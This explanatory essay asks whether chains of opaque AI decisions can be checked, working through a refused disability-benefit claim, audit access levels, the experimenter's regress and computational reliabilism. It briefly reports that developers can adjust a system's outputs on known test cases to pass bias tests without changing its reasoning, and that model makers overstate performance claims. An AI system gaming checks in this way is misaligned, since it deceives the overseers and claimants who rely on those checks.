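# Verifiability and trust in automated decisions: can a chain of black-box AI decisions be independently checked?

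## What is the difference between checking an AI decision and trusting it?

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that an official then signs. It predates the current wave of AI. Computers were already counting votes, approving loans, choosing taxpayers for audit and granting or denying visas when *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016) warned that the legal tools for overseeing human decision-makers often failed on machines. Many of today's systems are also black boxes, meaning that the people relying on them can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. Agencies and companies now join such systems into chains, in which the output of one system becomes the input of the next.

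Checking an AI decision means gathering evidence about whether a particular claim about it is true, while trusting it means acting on it and accepting the risk that it is wrong. Someone who receives a decision from a chain usually does some of both. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, call a claim verifiable when it is precise enough to be false and when evidence and arguments can make it more or less likely to be true. This standard is looser than formal verification, which seeks a mathematical proof, so it allows checks that raise confidence in a claim without proving it.

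### A refused benefit claim

Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit. She sends a form, two letters from her consultant and a physiotherapist's report. Four AI systems handle the claim. The first extracts facts from the documents, such as her diagnosis and how far she can walk. The second uses those facts to score the risk that the claim is unfounded. The third drafts the decision, and the fourth reviews the draft before an official releases it. She receives a two-page refusal that is fluently written and cites the right regulation at the top.

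She has only the letter. The extracted facts, the score and the reviewer's comments are held elsewhere, possibly by several companies. She suspects that something went wrong, but the problem could be a misread document, a score altered by hand or a bad reason for a correct decision. Evidence that would expose one of these problems may be useless for exposing another.

### Trust, trustworthiness and independent checks

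Trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property, so either can exist without the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, to trust people is to rely on their competence and willingness while being vulnerable to their letting you down. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes users as trusting an AI system to keep a "contract", meaning some stated behaviour. In this account, the system is trustworthy if it is capable of keeping the contract, and users' trust is warranted only if that trustworthiness causes it.

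Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but a user who trusts a model because of its interface would still trust it if someone made it worse without telling them. The paper suggests testing for this by measuring the user's trust, changing how good the model is, and measuring the trust again. If the trust doesn't change, it was unwarranted, even if the original model was good enough to trust. An official who accepts the refusal because the letter reads well has the same kind of unwarranted trust.

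Many philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for machines. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* points out, people rely on chairs and on the weather, but a chair that collapses has not betrayed anyone. On this view, people can rely on machinery but can trust only something with a will or a commitment. AI researchers are divided. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) contrasts Askell and colleagues' proposal for Anthropic's model Claude, which treats the system as a fit target of trust, with Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", a design to which honesty and dishonesty would not apply. The meaning of "trustworthiness" is also unsettled. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, found technical, psychological, ethical and social meanings that sometimes conflict. The refused claimant's situation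 is the same whichever terms are used. Somebody acted on an output without confirming it, and she suffers if it was wrong. She may not have trusted anything herself, since the agency chose the chain without giving her a say.

Checking and trusting are in tension. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if you trust a friend to drive straight home but then secretly follow the car all the way, you have stopped trusting the friend. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) accordingly treats fewer checks as more trust. In its game, an AI agent can spend a coin to verify a partner's answer, or save the coin and risk a fatal mistake. Agents checked a partner with a reliable record far less than one with no history, though a single early failure largely prevented this drop in checking. The same choice arises in a chain of AI decisions wherever one system passes its output to the next. For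 example, somebody has to decide whether the scoring system accepts the extracted facts without checking them.

Most people cannot check an AI decision themselves, so they rely on someone who can and have to trust that checker instead. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill describes audit as indirect evidence for people in this position, useful where institutions are opaque and the expertise is arcane. She adds that other people's confidence is no substitute for this evidence, since even a large number of people can all be wrong.

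Moving trust from the decision-maker to a checker helps only if the checker is independent, meaning that it doesn't rely on the decision-maker's word and is unlikely to share its errors. The first condition is familiar from accounting but often missing in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of the most capable systems use only public information and public products, and that developers who grant deeper access can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The second condition is easier to overlook. In the benefit chain, if the reviewing system runs on the same underlying model as the drafting system, it could misread the consultant's letter in the same way.

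### Secrecy, complexity and access

According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), a system can be a black box either because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. The obvious remedy for secrecy is disclosure, but Kroll and colleagues list reasons against it, including private data, trade secrets and the risk that tax cheats learn how to avoid an audit. A benefits agency could give similar reasons for keeping its risk score secret.

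Disclosure helps much less with complexity. In 2011 a programmer accidentally introduced a flaw, later known as Heartbleed, into OpenSSL, security software that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. The source code was public and experts worked with it regularly, yet the flaw went unnoticed for two and a half years, according to Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability*. Programmers write ordinary code like this line by line, whereas in machine learning the decision rule emerges from data. Kroll and colleagues note that the source code then exposes only the method of learning. The rule itself lies in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and a large model has billions of them.

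Kroll (2018) disagrees in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, arguing that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. The earlier article made a related point, that deploying a system nobody can interpret is a design decision for which its owner can be held accountable. If so, an agency that calls its system "too complex" is at least partly describing what it chose to buy.

How much an outsider can see depends on the access the owner grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access, with partial or "grey-box" access in between.

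| Access | What the outsider gets | What it allows | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries ("black-box") | Outputs for inputs of the outsider's choosing | Test sets; hand-made attempts to provoke failures | Internal workings, hidden filters, training data |
| Weights ("white-box") | The model's weights and internal activity, and the ability to retrain it | Faster searches for failures; study of internal mechanisms; drawing out dormant abilities | Usually the training data and how the owner deployed the model |
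| Company records ("outside-the-box") | Code, documentation, data, deployment details, internal test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a design choice; better-aimed tests | The model's behaviour, unless the outsider can also query it |

The boundaries between types of access are not firm. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access and excludes only the training data. It also argues that any audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because the answers come from the actual system and show how it would behave in practice. Google went further in its 2021 lobbying on the EU's AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify performance than reading source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Outsiders rarely get to compare black-box and white-box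 access in practice. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private.

The claimant also needs records from the day she was refused, because queries test only the system running now, which may have changed since then.

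### Four claims about one decision

"Can it be checked?" has no single answer, because a decision carries at least four separate claims.

The execution claim is that the named system, given the named input, produced this output. Kroll and colleagues imagine a traveller whom airport staff pull aside for a search. Even if the authorities publish their selection rule, she can still wonder whether the rule picked her or an official did on a whim. The benefit claimant would want evidence that the system versions the agency names ran on her file, that the scoring system received the same facts the extraction system produced, and that nobody changed the score afterwards.

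A check can confirm that a system produced a decision even if the system would not reliably produce the same decision again. Language models commonly choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the drafting system might produce a refusal on Tuesday and an approval on Wednesday from the same facts.

The repeatability claim is that running the same system on the same input gives the same output. Scientists have argued over this idea for decades, using inconsistent terms. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question but each use their own data. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* records that the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of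 computer scientists, adopted nearly the opposite usage in 2016 and reserves "repeatability" for a team rerunning its own work. In the National Academies' terms, rerunning the claimant's file is reproduction, no matter who does it.

Someone also has to decide what counts as the same output. The National Academies often expect numerical results to match exactly, down to the last bit, but accept a range of variation for some questions. The claimant would care whether a rerun refuses her again, and hardly at all whether it uses the same wording. A rerun needs her documents as she sent them, the exact model versions and the settings, so she would want the agency to have kept them. Missing detail of this sort is the main reason reruns fail in science, where several systematic efforts to reproduce computational results failed in more than half of their attempts. The National Academies also found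 that researchers check whether data and code are available far more often than they rerun them, and a decision nobody has checked still rests on trust, even if anyone could check it.

Getting the same result from a rerun is weak evidence that the result is correct, because the rerun can repeat an undetected error in the code. Suppose the consultant wrote that the claimant can walk 20 metres, but the extraction system recorded 200. If the system records 200 every time, each rerun will produce the same wrong refusal.

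The correctness claim is that the output is true, or is the right decision. In an example from the National Academies, three arrows bunched tightly in the outer ring of an archery target are precise but not accurate, and a spectator who does not know where the bull's-eye is cannot tell. Judging accuracy requires a known standard of truth, which in machine learning is called the ground truth, the correct answer as known from a source other than the system being tested. For walking distance, an assessor with a corridor of known length could supply one. The ground truth for the risk score is harder to define, because no obvious fact corresponds to one person's score of 70 out of 100.

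Here the claimant would probably ask for something close to replication, in which a second doctor examines her afresh, without the first file, and applies the same rules. New data can expose a mistake that a rerun would repeat. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* similarly argues that the habit in AI research of equating reproducibility with re-computation is too narrow. However, the National Academies warn that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct, and that a single failure does not refute it. For example, two careful doctors can disagree about a fluctuating illness.

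The grounds claim is that the decision rests on relevant and permitted reasons. It can be false even when a refusal is correct. Suppose the claimant does fall outside the rules, but her score was high because of her postcode. She still has a complaint, as does every other applicant in her street. Statistics may not reveal the problem, since Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also adjust the outputs on the test cases without changing the reasoning.

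Good grounds do not guarantee a correct result either. The chain might weigh only the medical evidence and still go wrong because the agency's scanner missed the page on which the consultant described a relapse. Kroll and colleagues make a similar distinction between "procedural regularity", the consistent use of announced rules in every case, and whether those rules are any good. An agency could prove that it applied a rule consistently even if the rule was a bad one.

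Under the grounds claim, the claimant would want to know which facts affected her score and whether the law allows the agency to use them. Because one system computed the score and another wrote her letter, she would also want to know whether the reasons in the letter are the ones that led to the refusal.

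## Why do critics say that reliance on AI rests on belief?

The refused claimant could ask the agency for evidence about each of these claims. Critics of automated decisions suspect that the agency would often have little to give her, because its own officials accepted the decision on faith. The parts of this argument come from sociologists and philosophers of science, and its strongest version is as follows.

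1. The people who rely on an AI system cannot follow how it gets from its input to its output.
2. For many decisions, they have no independently known right answer to compare with the output.
3. Someone who can neither follow the process nor compare the result has no evidence that this particular decision is right.
4. People accept such decisions anyway, because the systems have a reputation for sophistication.
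5. So their acceptance rests on belief in the system, and nobody has checked the decision.

Critics object that people would have accepted the AI's decisions even if they had been bad. Jacovi and colleagues call this unwarranted trust, and it can exist even when the decisions are good.

The word "many" in premise 2 matters because some results can be checked. Anyone can compare a sum with the right answer, but a lender never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Defenders of computational reliabilism dispute premise 3, holding that a good record can justify relying on a system whose inner workings nobody can see.

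### Enchanted determinism

Campolo and Crawford (2020) develop premises 1 and 4 in *Enchanted Determinism*. They write about deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most current AI, which uses many-layered networks. "Enchanted determinism" is their term for talking about these systems as magical and beyond present scientific knowledge, yet able to detect patterns that reveal people's identities, emotions and characters.

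The word "enchanted" comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who described modern life as "disenchanted" because people assume that no mysterious forces are at work and that they can in principle master everything by calculation. Deep learning fits this description badly because its own experts call it mysterious, even though it consists entirely of calculation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, told an interviewer that its success was still "a kind of magic".

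According to Campolo and Crawford, such talk flourishes when the systems succeed. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game left him "speechless", and a *Wired* reporter wrote of machines having moments of genius. Campolo and Crawford instead describe a program that had trained on a huge collection of past games and was optimising mathematically on a scale no human player could match.

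The article's other main example is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a classifier could correctly identify sexual orientation from dating-site photographs 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. They struggled to explain the result, and suggested that faces contain more information than the human brain can perceive. Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy figures took the place of an explanation and drew attention away from whether anyone should be sorting faces in this way. They also think the mystery is convenient for the makers of such systems, who can ask "how could we have known?" when something goes wrong.

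These examples support premise 1 much better than premise 2. The outputs could be checked against the rules of Go, which determine who won, and against the dating profiles, in which people described themselves. Critics of the face classifier mostly object to the basis for its classifications and to how it is used. For instance, it might have relied on how people pose for dating photographs, which a high accuracy figure would not reveal.

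### The experimenter's regress

The philosophical support for Premise 2 comes from a dispute in physics. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. His detector was a large aluminium bar that a passing wave should set vibrating very slightly. According to Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, Weber was reporting waves about a thousand times more often than physicists expected from the theory. Six other experiments found no waves.

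Either Weber was wrong or the other detectors were not good enough. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that the physicists could not settle this by experiment alone. In *Changing Order* (1985), he described a circle he called the experimenter's regress. To find out whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, you build a good detector and look. You judge whether the detector is good by whether it gives the correct result, but the correct result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, which is what you were trying to find out. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because the same doubt arises about whether the second team did it properly.

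Collins interviewed the scientists involved about how they judged one another's work. Their reasons included the size and prestige of an experimenter's university, his personality, his history of failures and his nationality, according to Feiten's seminar notes, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*. Collins concluded that the field had no set of scientific criteria that could establish whether a finding was valid. In *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981), he argued that the dispute ended around 1975 because Richard Garwin, one of Weber's critics, published a forthright negative verdict on ambiguous results and others followed him.

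Feiten points out that scientists may have relied on reputation even though better criteria were available, so the interviews alone don't prove that there were none. Similarly, for premise 4, officials who accept a risk score because its maker is famous may still have had another way to assess it.

### Two versions for AI decisions

Collins and Trevor Pinch brought the regress to a wider public in their 1993 book *The Golem*. In *Golem.AI*, Blunt (2025) applies the regress to systems that decide on loans, jobs and prison sentences, and finds two versions of it.

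The first version starts with how developers usually build such systems. They collect past human decisions, such as which applicants an employer hired, and train a model to predict them. They then test how often the model agrees with human decisions, and declare success if the agreement is high. High agreement is evidence that the model decides well only if the humans did, and Blunt notes that loan officers have discriminated by race and gender. Developers use human decisions as the standard simply because those are the data available.

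Suppose the benefits agency trained its risk score on old decisions by officials who were too quick to refuse people with fluctuating illnesses. A model that copied the officials' mistake would score higher when tested against their decisions than one that avoided it. This problem is easier to escape than the one in physics, because the agency could have doctors re-examine a sample of the old claimants and test the model against the new findings.

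The second version arises when the developer wants the system to make better decisions than people do. Agreement with humans cannot be the test, because a disagreement might be an improvement or a mistake. The developer needs an independent standard of a good decision, and Blunt argues that most complex decisions have none. The "right" sentence for a crime, for example, depends on values that people dispute. The developer instead trusts the process, meaning the choice of data, objective and model design. But the obvious way to show that a process is good is to show that it produces good decisions, which the developer cannot do without a standard.

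Blunt considers training the model on unusually careful human decision-makers, so that it could apply their diligence at high speed. This brings back the first version, since someone would still have to show that the careful people decide better. Blunt suggests that in practice, instead of such evidence, people rely on "technochauvinism", Meredith Broussard's term for the belief that technology is always superior. *Golem.AI* proposes a political remedy. If scientists escape the regress by debating until they agree on what counts as a valid result, then the public should have a comparable say over what counts as a good decision.

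Blunt includes medical treatment among the decisions that lack an objective standard, which seems too broad. Doctors and patients disagree about how to weigh a longer life against side effects, but they can usually establish whether a patient survived. Facts may therefore settle some parts of a decision but not others.

### Calibrating with planted signals

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied to Collins that physicists could escape the circle by testing a detector on a signal they had made themselves. Weber's critics injected pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, but missed them when they applied Weber's method of analysis. This showed how the instruments performed without anyone having to know whether gravitational waves were arriving.

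Calibration was only part of the case against Weber. The critics exchanged data and analysis programs, and still found no waves when they ran their own data through Weber's preferred procedure. Weber admitted a programming error that had produced spurious coincidences between his two detectors. He had also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, concludes that physicists made a reasoned judgement, although they had no formal rule for weighing the evidence.

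Collins answered that calibration assumes the planted signal affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the real one, and a critic can dispute that. One researcher at the time objected that an electrical pulse applied to one end of a bar is not equivalent to a gravitational wave acting on all of it. Weber later argued that real pulses were longer than his critics supposed. In notes to the encyclopedia entry, Franklin replies that the gravitational-wave case is unusual, because in most experiments the planted signal is clearly adequate. The critics had also searched for longer pulses and found nothing.

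Franklin's and Collins's views have since moved closer together. In a joint chapter, *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016), they agree that the acceptance of scientific results has a social component, and describe their remaining differences as ordinary disagreements between historians. Collins also denies ever having said that Weber's critics were irrational. The regress survives as a useful question about any calibration, which is whether the planted signal is enough like a real one.

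The teams behind LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States, and Virgo, in Italy, later took the idea further by having a few trusted colleagues secretly add fake signals to the detectors. In September 2010 a strong signal appeared. The analysts knew it might be fake but treated it as real, calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. After voting unanimously that the evidence was sufficient, they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

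The exercise tested the detectors, the software and the scientists' judgement together, much as a fake claim could test a whole chain of AI systems. It also exposed a weakness of planted cases, because a disagreement with the answer key can mean that the key is wrong. The analysts had identified two black holes in the direction of Canis Major, but the answer in the envelope was a neutron star and a black hole somewhere else in the sky. The answers differed because the injection team had used old software with two bugs. Once the analysts allowed for these, they recovered the right values.

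Planted cases can calibrate an AI system in the same way if the tester knows the right answer, the case resembles real ones, and the system can't recognise the test. The benefits agency could invent a claimant, write a consultant's letter giving her walking distance as 20 metres, and send it through the chain with the day's real files. If the first system extracts 200, the agency has found a fault without inspecting the model. If it extracts 20, the agency has some evidence that the system reads letters of that kind correctly, but perhaps very little about how it reads handwritten letters or bad scans.

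The risk score is much harder to calibrate because the tester cannot say what score the invented claimant should get without making the judgement that is in dispute. Franklin's reply therefore does not answer Blunt's second version of the regress where the "known" answer is only somebody's opinion.

The final answer on a planted case may also be correct despite an error at an earlier step. *ProbeAudit* (2026), which examines how AI systems choose scientific experiments, warns that naming a planted cause does not show that a system chose the best experiment. Similarly, the first system might misread a letter from an invented claimant who should be refused, and she might be refused anyway. An agency that looked only at the outcome would miss the error.

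### Evidence for the premises

Researchers inside the industry largely accept premise 1. Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that current systems are remarkably capable despite limited understanding of how or why they work. He distinguishes scientific understanding from "operational rigor", meaning reliable performance in practice, and says that deep learning has prioritized operational rigor. On this account, a developer can have good evidence that a system works without being able to explain it.

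The best available evidence for premise 2 concerns what developers say about their models, since few people outside the companies can fully test those statements. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check* (2026), audited 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model makers. Only 21% were directly verifiable using just the information released with them. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, used a different scale to rate 412 claims from evaluation reports and model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their models. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported, but only 26.3% of those about safety.

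Neither audit shows that the remaining claims are false, and both examine general statements about models, not decisions about individuals. Chaudhury's sample is also small, and the paper presents the audit as a proof of concept. The reasons for failure are more informative than the percentage. Claims mostly failed because of ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, or lack of access to the context of the evaluation. A developer could fix all of these without making the model any easier to understand, but may have little reason to do so. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) points out that competition tempts companies to overstate their systems' performance and that restricted access makes this easier.

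Experiments on over-reliance are relevant to premise 4. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

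The researchers assigned 121 participants to work alone and let the other 238 consult a chatbot if they wished. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one to each question, with a short justification. Participants with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. They followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

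| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In a further experiment with 450 people, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

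Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, and each worked through six cases in which they could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, and the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial was small and the cases were fictitious, but the participants were professionals working in their own field.

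These experiments show that people often accept wrong answers, but they don't show that a reputation for sophistication is the cause. Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow its mistakes. However, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI are typically keener on it because it seems magical. They also rated AI as less capable than better-informed people did, according to a summary in beSpacific's *Why Understanding AI Doesn't Necessarily Lead People to Embrace It*. These findings fit Campolo and Crawford's idea of enchantment better than they fit technochauvinism, though people who want to use AI won't necessarily accept a particular answer from it.

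Shaw and Nave acknowledge that relying on a statistically superior system can be the best policy, and their chatbot was wrong far more often than a useful assistant would be. It matters more for the belief argument that participants could have checked the answers themselves without knowing how the chatbot worked. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, so the answer must be wrong.

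### From "cannot be inspected" to "cannot be checked"

The argument goes wrong at premise 3, which assumes that people can get evidence about a decision only by following the process or comparing the result with a known answer. In looser versions, critics also skip premise 2 and move directly from "nobody can see how it works" to "nobody can check it".

That step fails even in the critics' own examples. Spectators who could not explain AlphaGo's 37th move could still use the rules of Go to confirm that the program had won. Weber's critics found that his method of analysis missed pulses they had planted by comparing its inputs with its outputs. Collins conceded that the regress did not trouble a type of laser he had studied, because everyone agreed that a working one could vaporise concrete.

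Opacity makes some claims about a decision harder to check than others. It is a serious obstacle to checking the grounds claim but matters much less for the execution and repeatability claims, which can be checked without understanding the model. For the correctness claim, the main obstacle is often the lack of an agreed right answer, which full transparency would not solve. Even if an agency published every line of a simple scoring formula, people would still disagree about what score a claimant deserved.

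The belief argument is therefore strongest for the risk score, where the official can see neither the reasons nor a right answer to compare it with. It is much weaker for the extracted walking distance. An official who accepts "200 metres" without opening the consultant's letter is also relying on belief, but could check the figure in a minute by reading the letter.

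## Can trust be justified without seeing inside the system?

Some philosophers think an official could be justified in relying on the risk score if a reliable method produced it. If they are right, the belief argument fails even in its strongest case.

### Epistemic opacity and dependence on experts

In the philosopher Paul Humphreys's standard definition, a process is epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits prevent anyone from knowing them all. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish between lacking access to the steps and having access but too little time to check them all.

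Humphreys attributed opacity to the speed of computers. If a computer ran slowly enough, a person could in principle examine every step, but then the computer would be useless. He concluded in 2004 that computational scientists had to stop insisting on transparency, and left open what should replace it. Julian Newman instead sees opacity as a symptom of bad software engineering, because people can find and correct the errors in a well-structured program. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, since programmers deliberately hide the details of one component from the people who work on another.

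People relied on things they couldn't check long before computers. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He argued that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it, provided you have good reason to think someone else does. If you insisted on working everything out for yourself, you would often end up with worse beliefs.

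Hardwig's argument applies only partly to AI. A physicist who relies on a colleague's measurement can ask for the colleague's reasons, and so can a rival. With an opaque risk score, there may be nobody who can give the reasons for it. Reliabilists try to solve this problem by basing justification on how often a method gets things right.

### Computational reliabilism

*Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) describes reliabilism, in its simplest form, as the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. A reliable process is one that tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory from 1979, counted normal perception and good reasoning as reliable, and wishful thinking and guesswork as unreliable. The believer doesn't have to know why the process works, so people can be justified in trusting their eyes without knowing any optics.

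Durán and Formanek applied this theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning and contrasts two definitions of a justified belief in an algorithm's output:

- **Transparency:** someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached the output, and the believer has reasons to think that this was the path.
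- **Computational reliabilism:** a reliable algorithm produced the output. Such an algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and people must have specified, coded and maintained it using "reliability indicators".

Durán treats reliability as a propensity to get things right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. The indicators are the evidence for that propensity, and he divides them into three types. His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19.

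| Type of indicator | What it includes | Example from BenevolentAI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Data handling, validation, error rates, the past success of the techniques used | A search technique with a good record on this kind of problem |
| Scientific practice | Expert knowledge and accepted theory built into the system | A graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs |
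| Social construction of reliability | Debate, testing and replication by other people | Critics warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems, and its proponents accepted limits on its use |

Durán's example of an algorithm that fails this test is a neural network that sorted faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on more than 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people wanted by the police or convicted in court. Durán reports that the network was right about 95% of the time, but the figure of 0.954 is actually an "area under the curve", the probability that the network would give a randomly chosen "criminal" photograph a higher score than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one.

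Wu and Zhang tried to rule out a fluke by retraining the network with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve, so the original network had probably found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that the original network's output still didn't justify believing that any particular person was a criminal. The network had good technical indicators but lacked scientific ones, because what counts as a crime depends on law and social circumstances, and the network used nothing from criminology, psychology or law.

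Durán also argues that transparency would not have helped, because the network's inner workings could explain its high score but could not justify believing its outputs. This argument seems hasty, because if inspection had shown that the network was responding to facial expressions, that would have been a good reason to distrust it. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of explanation methods could make a similar argument.

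The example also shows how much his theory depends on the indicators. The network fails to count as reliable because nobody had a good reason to expect the same success elsewhere, though it might well qualify if "reliable" meant only "usually right on photographs like these". Similarly, an official who wants to rely on the risk score needs to know more than how often it agreed with past decisions.

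### The generality problem

Any decision belongs to many classes, and a system may be reliable for some classes but not others. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, illustrate this with a woman, Smith, who looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. She is using vision, which is fairly reliable. She is also identifying a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable but works here because the obstruction is a window. Under reliabilism, we cannot tell whether her belief is justified until somebody specifies which of these processes counts.

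Conee and Feldman insist on a general rule for choosing the process. Picking it after deciding whether the belief seems justified would be like explaining every horse race by saying that the winner was "the suitable type of horse". After examining answers based on common sense, science and context, they call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

Statisticians have a similar difficulty, called the reference class problem. Buchholz (2023) explains in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* that it arises whenever someone applies statistical evidence to an individual, because the individual belongs to several classes and the evidence may differ between them. Suppose the agency's extraction system reads 99% of typed letters correctly but only 80% of handwritten ones, and 19 letters in 20 are typed. The agency can truthfully advertise an accuracy of about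 98%, but a claimant whose consultant writes by hand should care more about the 80%. Accuracy on this consultant's handwriting would be more relevant still, but the agency may have only two of his letters, too few to estimate it reliably.

Judging a system's reliability by its record on the wrong class of cases can be disastrous. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers had reused guidance software that worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently, so the software's good record on Ariane 4 didn't show that it would work on Ariane 5. The new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the software to store, and about 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

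Reliabilists can reply that the generality problem may affect every major theory of justification, a recent suggestion that Kampa notes in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*. If so, the problem is a poor reason to prefer a rival theory, but the claimant still doesn't know which accuracy figure applies to her. The agency could help by choosing the classes before it runs any tests and publishing the results for each one. It might still choose badly, but it could no longer pick the class with the highest accuracy after seeing the results.

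### Who vouches for the indicators?

Under ordinary reliabilism, a process has to be reliable, but nobody has to show that it is. Durán and Formanek think scientists also need reasons to trust the methods that establish reliability. For example, a simulation that starts from random numbers is trustworthy only if the random-number generator is. The generator needs its own evidence, which needs further evidence in turn. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

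Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises the related problem of how the indicators' credibility passes to the outputs. A developer might employ distinguished experts and follow good coding practices, yet build a system that misreads handwritten letters. Durán acknowledges that indicators can conflict and that he has no complete account of how to rank or weigh them. An agency with excellent documentation and mediocre test results therefore couldn't use his theory to tell whether it had enough evidence.

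He argues that science has always worked like this. People trust microscopes because of the laws of optics, the skill of the users and a scientific community that can reject bad observations, though none of these guarantees a correct result. This defence works well for drug discovery, where independent researchers could publish their objections to baricitinib, but less well for a benefits agency whose supplier ran the tests, chose the experts and kept the results private. A community's acceptance is also poor evidence if its members are swayed by prestige, as Collins found in the dispute behind the experimenter's regress.

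### A person wrongly refused

Suppose the benefit chain decides 10,000 claims and gets 98% of them right. The official then has the same reason to trust the 200 wrong decisions as the 9,800 correct ones, and a claimant can't work out from the success rate whether her refusal is one of the 200. A reliabilist can reply that justified beliefs are sometimes false, and that the official behaved reasonably. That may excuse the official, but the claimant still has no way to find the mistake.

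Humphreys argued that a system's reliability depends on how serious its errors are as well as how often they occur. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition system with an excellent record that misidentifies one person as a crime suspect. The error barely changes the system's accuracy, but in Humphreys's view it can justify no longer calling the system reliable.

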